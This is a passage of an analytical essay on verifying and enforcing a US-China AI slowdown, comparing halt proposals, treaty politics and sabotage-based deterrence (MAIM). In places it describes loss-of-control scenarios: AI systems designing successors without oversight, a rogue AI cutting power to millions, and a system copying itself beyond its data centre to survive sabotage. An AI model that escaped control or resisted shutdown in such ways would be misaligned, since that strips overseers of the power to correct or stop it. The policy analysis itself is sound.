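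| Whistleblowers | False records and the real purpose of a project | Projects with few staff, or frightened ones | It depends on legal protection, which differs greatly between countries |

A chip register is plausible because so few companies design and make advanced AI chips. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. He adds that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

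But a register can miss some chips. American officials are investigating suspected chip smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China is also building its own chip industry, so a register that covered only Western suppliers would become less complete each year.

People disagree about whether the remaining tools are ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would be enough. Inspectors could work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them, read digital records and examine equipment by hand, much as they do at banks and nuclear plants. Starting an unapproved training run would then be like trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. But Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told interviewer Liron Shapira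 that the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not exist today.

Both may be right, because they assume different amounts of access. If China let American inspectors live in its laboratories, the inspectors would not need exotic technology. But there is no good way yet to check a rival that will not let inspectors in, or will show them only part of its work.

Daley expects states to restrict access because an inspector who can confirm that a training run is legal may also learn how the model works or how to attack the data centre. Chips that use cryptography to prove how much computing they have done, without showing the training method, would reduce this conflict between inspection and secrecy but not remove it. As AI gets better at analysing records, it can detect more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same data. States may then share less, and the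 extra doubt about compliance gives domestic opponents a reason to demand even more intrusive checks.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a rival's AI progress without its permission. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says the United States has followed China's AI progress closely for years, probably since 2015. But an agency that discovers a breach may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, which makes it hard to persuade other countries to impose a penalty.

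Using several detection methods together should help. If chip records, satellites and whistleblowers each have an even chance of exposing a secret project in time, and their failures are unrelated, only one project in eight will escape all three. But a government can defeat all three together by putting smuggled chips in a disguised building and keeping its engineers isolated. The failures are then related, as they can be with the safety barriers in a reactor, and a project's chance of escaping detection is higher than one in eight.

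### From an off switch to an audit

The proposals differ mostly in how much development they would stop. The most restrictive comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends that governments first build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere) and later use it to halt that work. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe that progress could resume without a catastrophe, which might take decades.

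MIRI's *Summary* describes how a short pause could lead to a long moratorium. An AI disaster might persuade governments to order the pause, although they could also act without one. If the United States were confident that other countries' systems did not yet pose a threat, it might pause alone and use its restraint as leverage for a global pause. Governments would use that time to arrange the moratorium, under which specialised AI for medicine could continue. They would track chips, restrict the publication of algorithms that make superintelligence cheaper to build, and steer leading researchers towards safer work.

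The plan's most attractive feature is that governments can build the switch without first agreeing that they will need it. If building it takes three years and a clear warning comes only one year before the danger, they have to start two years before the warning.

Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
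| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to get there first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they apply to a halt that governments actually achieve. The drawbacks the two list include the difficulty of achieving a halt, the delay to AI's benefits and the lack of a complete strategy. A halt that failed halfway, leaving a few states with secret projects, would deserve much worse ratings.

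The AI Futures Project, whose researchers expect superintelligence soon, wants to slow it down rather than rule it out indefinitely. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory system with China the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, a series of alarming AI advances convinces American leaders that they have lost control of events. They cannot slow down alone because their analysts expect China to continue, so they negotiate with China.

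The deal bans "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the world uses the extra decade to make AI safe, spread its power widely and keep the changes reversible. Even with this slowdown, economic growth roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work.

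Plan A gives up fewer of AI's benefits than a halt does, so it should win support more easily. But it may be harder to verify. Any large training run would breach a halt, while Plan A requires inspectors to distinguish permitted progress from forbidden progress, perhaps inside the same building.

Another recent proposal would make inspectors' work easier by changing the chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new frontier models and produce "inference-only" chips instead. Wesley Holliday, one of them, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips could run existing models efficiently but would be impractical for training new ones. The pause might last ten years. Factories are easier to watch than training runs, although governments would still have to account for all the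 older chips.

Craig Martin and Michael Kelly make one of the more modest proposals, in two articles for the website Just Security. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they propose constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Governments could verify these constraints, companies could report on them and independent auditors could check them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly favours a pact that would not require the two governments to trust each other, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

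A limited pact can work with weaker verification than a halt, as long as cheating on it brings a smaller gain. A company that skips one audit might save a few weeks, while a country that secretly built superintelligence during a worldwide halt might gain an enormous lead. But if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, companies could pass every audit and still build something that nobody can control.

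### Would China cheat?

NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. NIPP says American companies would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet behaviour under nuclear agreements.

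Even if this is right about China's intentions, it is mainly an argument for strong verification and against relying on promises. Chinese officials could also doubt American promises, since a new president can abandon a predecessor's policy. CFR says China is wary of arms control, partly because China believes nuclear negotiations weakened the Soviet Union. That wariness is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is eager to sign an agreement and cheat.

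R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* objects that AI has no equivalent of warship tonnage, which the naval treaties of the 1920s could limit. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that breaks the rules looks just like one that obeys them.

Chips and electricity are the closest equivalent to tonnage. They indicate how much computing a country can do, but not how well it uses that computing. In the table at the start, a cheat with 1,000 chips becomes eight times faster in three years without buying anything. MIRI's restrictions on publication are meant to slow such gains, and Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms. These rules would interfere with ordinary science, and a state could evade them by keeping its discoveries secret.

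A limit on chips would therefore stay useful for longer if most improvements in algorithms need big experiments, because the limit would slow those improvements too. If a small team without large computers can find a method that needs far less computing power, even a perfect chip register will fail. Miotti thinks advances in hardware and algorithms could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and concludes that governments should act now. A sceptic could use the same forecast to argue that a ban would fail soon after governments had made sacrifices for it.

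### Who would control the switch?

An authority that could stop AI projects anywhere would be very powerful. It might favour the countries that founded it, or let them keep systems that other countries could not have. *China US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter survey of Chinese opinion, includes an expert's warning that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

MIRI replies that any safe path requires some coordination, and so leaves fewer people in control. It thinks the danger is worse if one country wins a race first and then uses its dominance to impose a halt. MIRI considers the risk of lasting authoritarian rule "relatively low" if many countries build the off switch together, but Barnett and Scher rate that risk as medium in their own table.

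This reply shows that an early agreement is safer than a late one, but not who would restrain the inspectors. The designers of an inspection authority could limit its access to chips and training records, give several countries a say in its decisions and require them to renew its powers regularly. But each safeguard would slow the authority down, and it may have only months to respond to a breach.

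### Sixty-seven senators

Jeremie Harris and his brother Edouard interviewed leading arms-control negotiators for *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. They concluded that there will be no treaty if things continue as they are. Jeremie told Shapira that the need for Senate ratification alone makes a treaty a "non-starter".

Ratifying a treaty takes two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them vote. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold 56 seats after November's elections, so a treaty that every Democrat supported would still need 11 Republicans. Getting those votes would be difficult but not absurd. Wiblin cites polls in which two thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly, and some Republican senators already want to regulate it. In September 1963, the Senate approved the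 partial nuclear test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19.

A president could also make an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's consent. His successor could drop it just as easily, so China might not rely on it for a ten-year slowdown. At the moment, the president is a bigger obstacle than the Senate, because the Senate can't vote on a treaty that he refuses to negotiate.

The Harris brothers expect a disaster to push the United States and China into a deal. In one of their examples, a rogue AI leaves 93 million people without electricity for a month, and two million die. They think Trump would then deal directly with Xi Jinping without waiting for a treaty. They want the United States to prepare tools for enforcing such a deal before a disaster happens.

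The nuclear test ban, which followed the Cuban missile crisis, supports the view that a scare can help rivals reach an agreement. But the crisis killed very few people, and both leaders understood what had happened. After an AI disaster, the two governments might disagree about who was responsible, or the system might still be spreading. Preparing verification beforehand makes sense whether one expects a treaty or an emergency deal, and it is much less risky than counting on a disaster large enough to frighten leaders but small enough to survive.

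### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says they still lack the bureaucratic structures to develop and carry out agreements. The Trump administration resumed talks on AI in September 2026 as part of its trade negotiations with China. China's commerce ministry called that meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

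Later that month, Xi visited the White House. The American statement announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese statement said the countries could continue their dialogue, prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. These arrangements resemble the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow more than that year's test ban. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that they don't restrain either country's development and include no means of verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make misunderstandings less likely.

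China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to continue its AI dialogue with the United States, but insisted on a central role for the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

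On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

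VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. It also quotes Trump as declaring on the same trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Yet Mint cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both he and Xi want regulations. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange they had promised for November.

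The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but its details are vague. Just before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Each government also has to learn about an incident before it can warn the other. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that no US federal law makes AI companies report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that September's White House accord does not oblige them to tell a regulator. The main American testing body has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides the work among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many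 of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

Each country could fix much of this at home without waiting for the other. Wiblin sees signs that a rule requiring companies to report incidents to Congress might win enough votes from both parties to override a presidential veto.

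## Can threats of sabotage keep AI projects in check?

If governments cannot agree on limits, or don't trust inspectors to catch cheating, each could threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance. A government needs to know much more about its rival to stop a project than to avenge an attack, which makes this threat different from nuclear deterrence, though supporters often compare the two.

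### What makes a threat work?

Deterrence means making an action less attractive by attaching bad consequences to it. The United States, for example, tries to deter China from invading Taiwan with the possibility of military intervention and severe economic penalties. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis draws on deterrence research to set out what a successful threat requires.

A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival has to cross some line to get what it wants and knows where that line is. The state making the threat must be able to tell when the rival crosses the line, have the means to respond, and be resolved enough to accept what it would lose by responding. The response must set the rival back more than crossing the line would benefit it, and the rival must care about what it stands to gain and lose.

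The opponent also needs some assurance that it will be safe if it complies. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection will stop paying if the gang breaks his windows anyway.

A state can try to deter a rival's AI project by threatening denial, which means making the project fail, or punishment, which means inflicting some further harm. Suppose the rival would gain 1,000 points if the project succeeded and lose the 20 points it had invested if the state wrecked it. Denial alone deters the rival only if the state has at least a 98% chance of stopping the project. If the state would also do 500 points of damage elsewhere whenever it stopped the project, a 66% chance would be enough. For a prize of 100 points, the two figures fall to 83% and 16%. Superintelligence is supposed to be an enormous prize, so a threat that relies on denial alone has to be almost certain to work.

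### Why rivals might sabotage a bid for dominance

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers were already approaching a form of deterrence over AI, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Either way, they would have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

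The clearest line that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. They think a state could disrupt an intelligence recursion because it would need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. The supply of the best chips is also fragile, and a powerful state could block it for months or years.

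The response would follow an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps. A state might start with covert interference in a training run and move on to open cyberattacks. If those failed, it might physically attack data centres and, as a last resort, widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this ladder clear in advance and keep discussing which projects would be unacceptable. They also propose inspections and other ways for each side to see what the other is doing. And they want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This last proposal would be hard for a government to accept, because it would have to leave some of its most valuable technology open to attack so that its rivals felt safe.

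MAIM can be read as a prediction or a recommendation, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend it as both. They expect states to consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they think rules would make it less chaotic. Anyone who defends the prediction has to answer MIRI's 2025 question of why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from controlling exports. Perhaps no project had come close enough to dominance, or governments did not believe that any would.

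### How is this different from nuclear deterrence?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. They think MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The table is based mainly on their comparison.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
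| When the response comes | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether rivals can see the trigger | Yes, they can detect incoming missiles | Perhaps not, if the project is hidden or its abilities are hard to judge |
| Whether the response will work | Almost certainly, because enough weapons would survive a first strike | Uncertain, because developers can rebuild and start again |
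| Whether the technology could act by itself | No, a warhead does nothing until someone launches it | Possibly, if an AI system escapes control |
| Whether both sides understand the arrangement | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A country attacking an AI project does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it may not need to reveal itself.

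That answers some of the objections, but a government that acts early has to rely on a forecast, whereas one that retaliates knows it has been attacked. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency identifies 90% of the real ones but also raises a false alarm about 10% of the others. Only about a third of its alarms would be genuine, so most of the projects attacked by a government that acted on every alarm would be harmless.

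The political scientist Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither superpower being able to get away with a first strike. Under MAIM, he argues, striking first becomes a standing policy.

### Where would the line be?

AI research can be automated gradually, without any single event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. A state that automates a few more tasks each month may never take a step large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". METR's finding that AI help nearly doubles the speed of Anthropic's progress suggests that developers may already be partway through this process, although people still direct the research.

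MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and often find ways to make a model more capable after training it. A model built for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research. A foreign government watching from a distance would find it even harder to tell when such a model crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. People also obey laws that use vague terms such as "reasonable". They add that if talks failed to make the limits clear, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

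The power-grid example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if a cyberattack cut off electricity across America, and the only uncertainty is how Washington would respond. With automated research, rivals may also disagree about whether the forbidden event has happened. The United States and China would have no court to settle that disagreement in the way that courts settle what "reasonable" means.

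### Could a rival hide its project or finish it too soon?

Today's largest AI projects are easy to find, but Wildeford and Delaney think future ones might be spread over many sites or hidden underground. Even if a rival could see the buildings, it might not know how powerful the system inside was. AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, published a critique arguing that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

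Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, and it would get inspections only after the threat had worked. The government could instead threaten other targets unless the rival opened its laboratories, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

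Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and need no new agreement to do so. But their argument also relied on AI companies having poor security. Anthropic says it has since strengthened its protection against theft, which could also keep a rival government from seeing or disrupting its work.

According to Barnett and Scher, deterrence by sabotage needs security good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough to let rival states see and sabotage the project. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level of security, or how a government could explain it to voters.

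The threat could also fail if an intelligence recursion moves too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond, a possibility MIRI cites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. But climbing the escalation ladder takes time. Suppose it has four steps, and a rival needs two months to try each one and see whether it has worked. If a recursion takes six months and the rival notices it after two, it has time for only the two mildest steps. The rival would then have to skip ahead to a physical attack or let the project finish.

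### What if sabotage only delays a project?

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier version if someone interferes. Destroying the hardware is also difficult. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iranian nuclear equipment, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may be divided among many sites, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power before it spread. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

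Abecassis has seen both countries use covert sabotage in strategy games about AI. The sabotage slowed development but did not stop it, even when players went as far as physical attacks. The games are a small sample, and their results depend partly on the designers' assumptions.

Slowing a rival may still be useful. If sabotage destroys half of each month's progress, a project that would have taken two years takes four. That leaves more time for safety research and negotiation, as long as the rival does not respond by hiding its next project or spending less on safety to catch up.

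A delay may not deter anyone. In an earlier paper, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. In the example at the start, sabotage with a 70% chance of success would not deter a state that had invested 20 points to win 1,000. Adding 500 points of punishment would deter it, but would turn an attack on a data centre into something much closer to war.

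Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to continue its AI project. The state would have to spend money on protecting the project, leaving less for research, and might choose a less threatening way to develop AI. If it refused to negotiate and kept adding defences, its rivals would have better evidence of what it intended. This is a reasonable case that threats of sabotage could slow AI projects, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they would deter every state from bidding for dominance.

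### How would a nuclear power respond?

A country that attacks data centres may provoke the war it wants to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney point to a 2018 American policy statement that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack would be even more provocative, especially since most people regard training an AI model as a normal business activity. China might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

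Suppose Chinese leaders rate the harm from American dominance at 500 points, and think that attacking data centres has a 50% chance of preventing it. They also see a 5% chance that the attack would lead to a nuclear war, whose harm they rate at 2,000 points. The expected harm from escalation is 100 points, so they should attack only if they think there is more than a 40% chance that the American project will otherwise bring dominance. If they rate the harm from nuclear war at 10,000 points, they should not attack even if they are certain that the project will succeed.

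The threat of sabotage is therefore credible only if the leaders making it have great faith in the power of superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports say Chinese experts expect AI competition to be gradual, with no sudden moment of defeat. Leaders who share that view have little reason to risk nuclear war by sabotaging a data centre.

If both sides came to believe that a sudden victory was possible, the danger would be greater. Each would watch the other's research for signs of a breakthrough, knowing that it might have to strike before it was sure. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

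Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also deny that their policy is aggressive, because they regard seeking total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They think a known ladder of responses is safer than leaving each government to improvise.

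Racing could lead to attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM, but the policy can still make that danger worse. A government that publicly promises to attack may feel bound to do so even when it doubts the evidence, because backing down would weaken its later threats.

Keeping an attack secret also conflicts with using it as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it knows who is responsible, but they also want the early steps on the ladder to communicate rising concern. If a training run fails mysteriously, engineers may blame a software fault or suspect the wrong country. An attacker who makes the message clear gives up secrecy and is more likely to face retaliation.

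### Surviving a rival's lead

Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's critics, has since proposed a different approach with David Frelinger. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy aims to make the United States able to withstand a rival's progress without having to stop it. It is inspired by the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The best-known example is the missile submarine, which made a surprise attack less tempting because the victim could still retaliate.

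The strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient to attack. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces changed, so that even a temporary lead would not encourage the rival to start a war. Another RAND researcher, Jackson (2026), argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a resilient country could be beaten to advanced AI and still pull ahead later.

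Mazarr describes a similar plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI, stay close to the frontier, and protect its data centres by dispersing, concealing and fortifying them. Under MAIM, rivals might see some of those protections as preparation for a bid for dominance, so a country would struggle to reassure its rival under both plans at once.

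In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection works even against an unknown attacker, whereas a government can't retaliate against a saboteur it can't identify. Reassurance could include sharing technology, so that a rival would lose something by attacking.

Tolerating a rival's lead in AI makes sense only if a country can survive it. Mazarr thinks it can, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Fearon's doubts that a leading country could escape nuclear retaliation support this view. But if the recent speed-up that Amodei describes continues until one country is years ahead in every important field, preparations made for a small lead may fail.

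In the example of the Chinese leaders, anyone who put the chance of American dominance below 40% should prefer enduring an American lead to attacking. Above that figure, the choice would depend on how much resilience could reduce the harm. A government may not need to choose between the two policies for many years, and most of the defences would also help against terrorists and ordinary hackers.

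### What if the danger is one's own AI?

MAIM offers some protection against a government that is reckless with its own technology. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is a likely way to lose control of AI, because AI systems would design their successors with little human oversight. Foreign sabotage could stop a project that its owners wrongly believed to be safe. Even allies might want to stop it, since losing control would threaten them too.

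But this protection would fail if a system became dangerous before the project reached the agreed line. Sabotage might also come too late if the AI had already copied itself to other computers, because destroying its original data centre would not remove the copies. Developers who expect an attack also have a reason to work faster and more secretly, and secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice a problem.

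Rideout does not slow AI development, so it does little to keep a country from losing control of its own system. Some of its defences could limit the damage from a less capable system, such as one that attacked power grids or communications. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercises, which Predd and colleagues helped to run, wanted similar preparations before a crisis. Mazarr also includes research into aligning and controlling AI, and ways to detect a loss of control early. None of this would help much against a superintelligence that could defeat every human defence. The country that built it might be unable to turn it off, even with resilient industry and excellent protection against foreign attack.

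### Would threats help or hurt an agreement?

Sabotage could provide the penalty needed to enforce an agreement. In the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma, a country gained 10 points by racing against a cautious rival. If racing also brought a 25% chance of sabotage that took away 60 points, the expected penalty would be 15 points, more than the 10 gained, and both countries could safely hold back.

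The threat works only if it is aimed at cheating. If a country that kept the agreement had a 10% chance of being sabotaged by mistake, it would lose an average of 6 points by holding back. The extra penalty for racing would then fall from 15 points to 9, which is not enough to cancel the gain from racing. Better inspections would catch more cheats and reduce attacks on countries that had kept the agreement.

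Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a natural route to such an agreement, because rivals who fear sabotage have a reason to set up the inspections they have so far neglected. But what inspectors learn could also help an attacker, so a government that expects to be sabotaged even if it complies will keep inspectors out.

The threats are more likely to support an agreement if the line that triggers sabotage comes early. MIRI suggests limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor than research. An early line would also leave time to talk after a breach before anyone attacked, but it would hold back some useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could make earlier lines possible, so they and MIRI disagree less on this point than their dispute suggests.

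Leaders also need to be able to sign an agreement without seeming to surrender. Wildeford and Delaney warn that voters may see concessions to a country threatening sabotage as giving in to blackmail. Barnett and Scher suggest studying how promises of non-aggression and ways to share AI's benefits could help countries move from mutual threats to an agreement. A government could promise never to attack a project that inspectors had approved, while keeping the right to act against one that broke the rules. It would have to keep that promise even when its rival's approved project was ahead.
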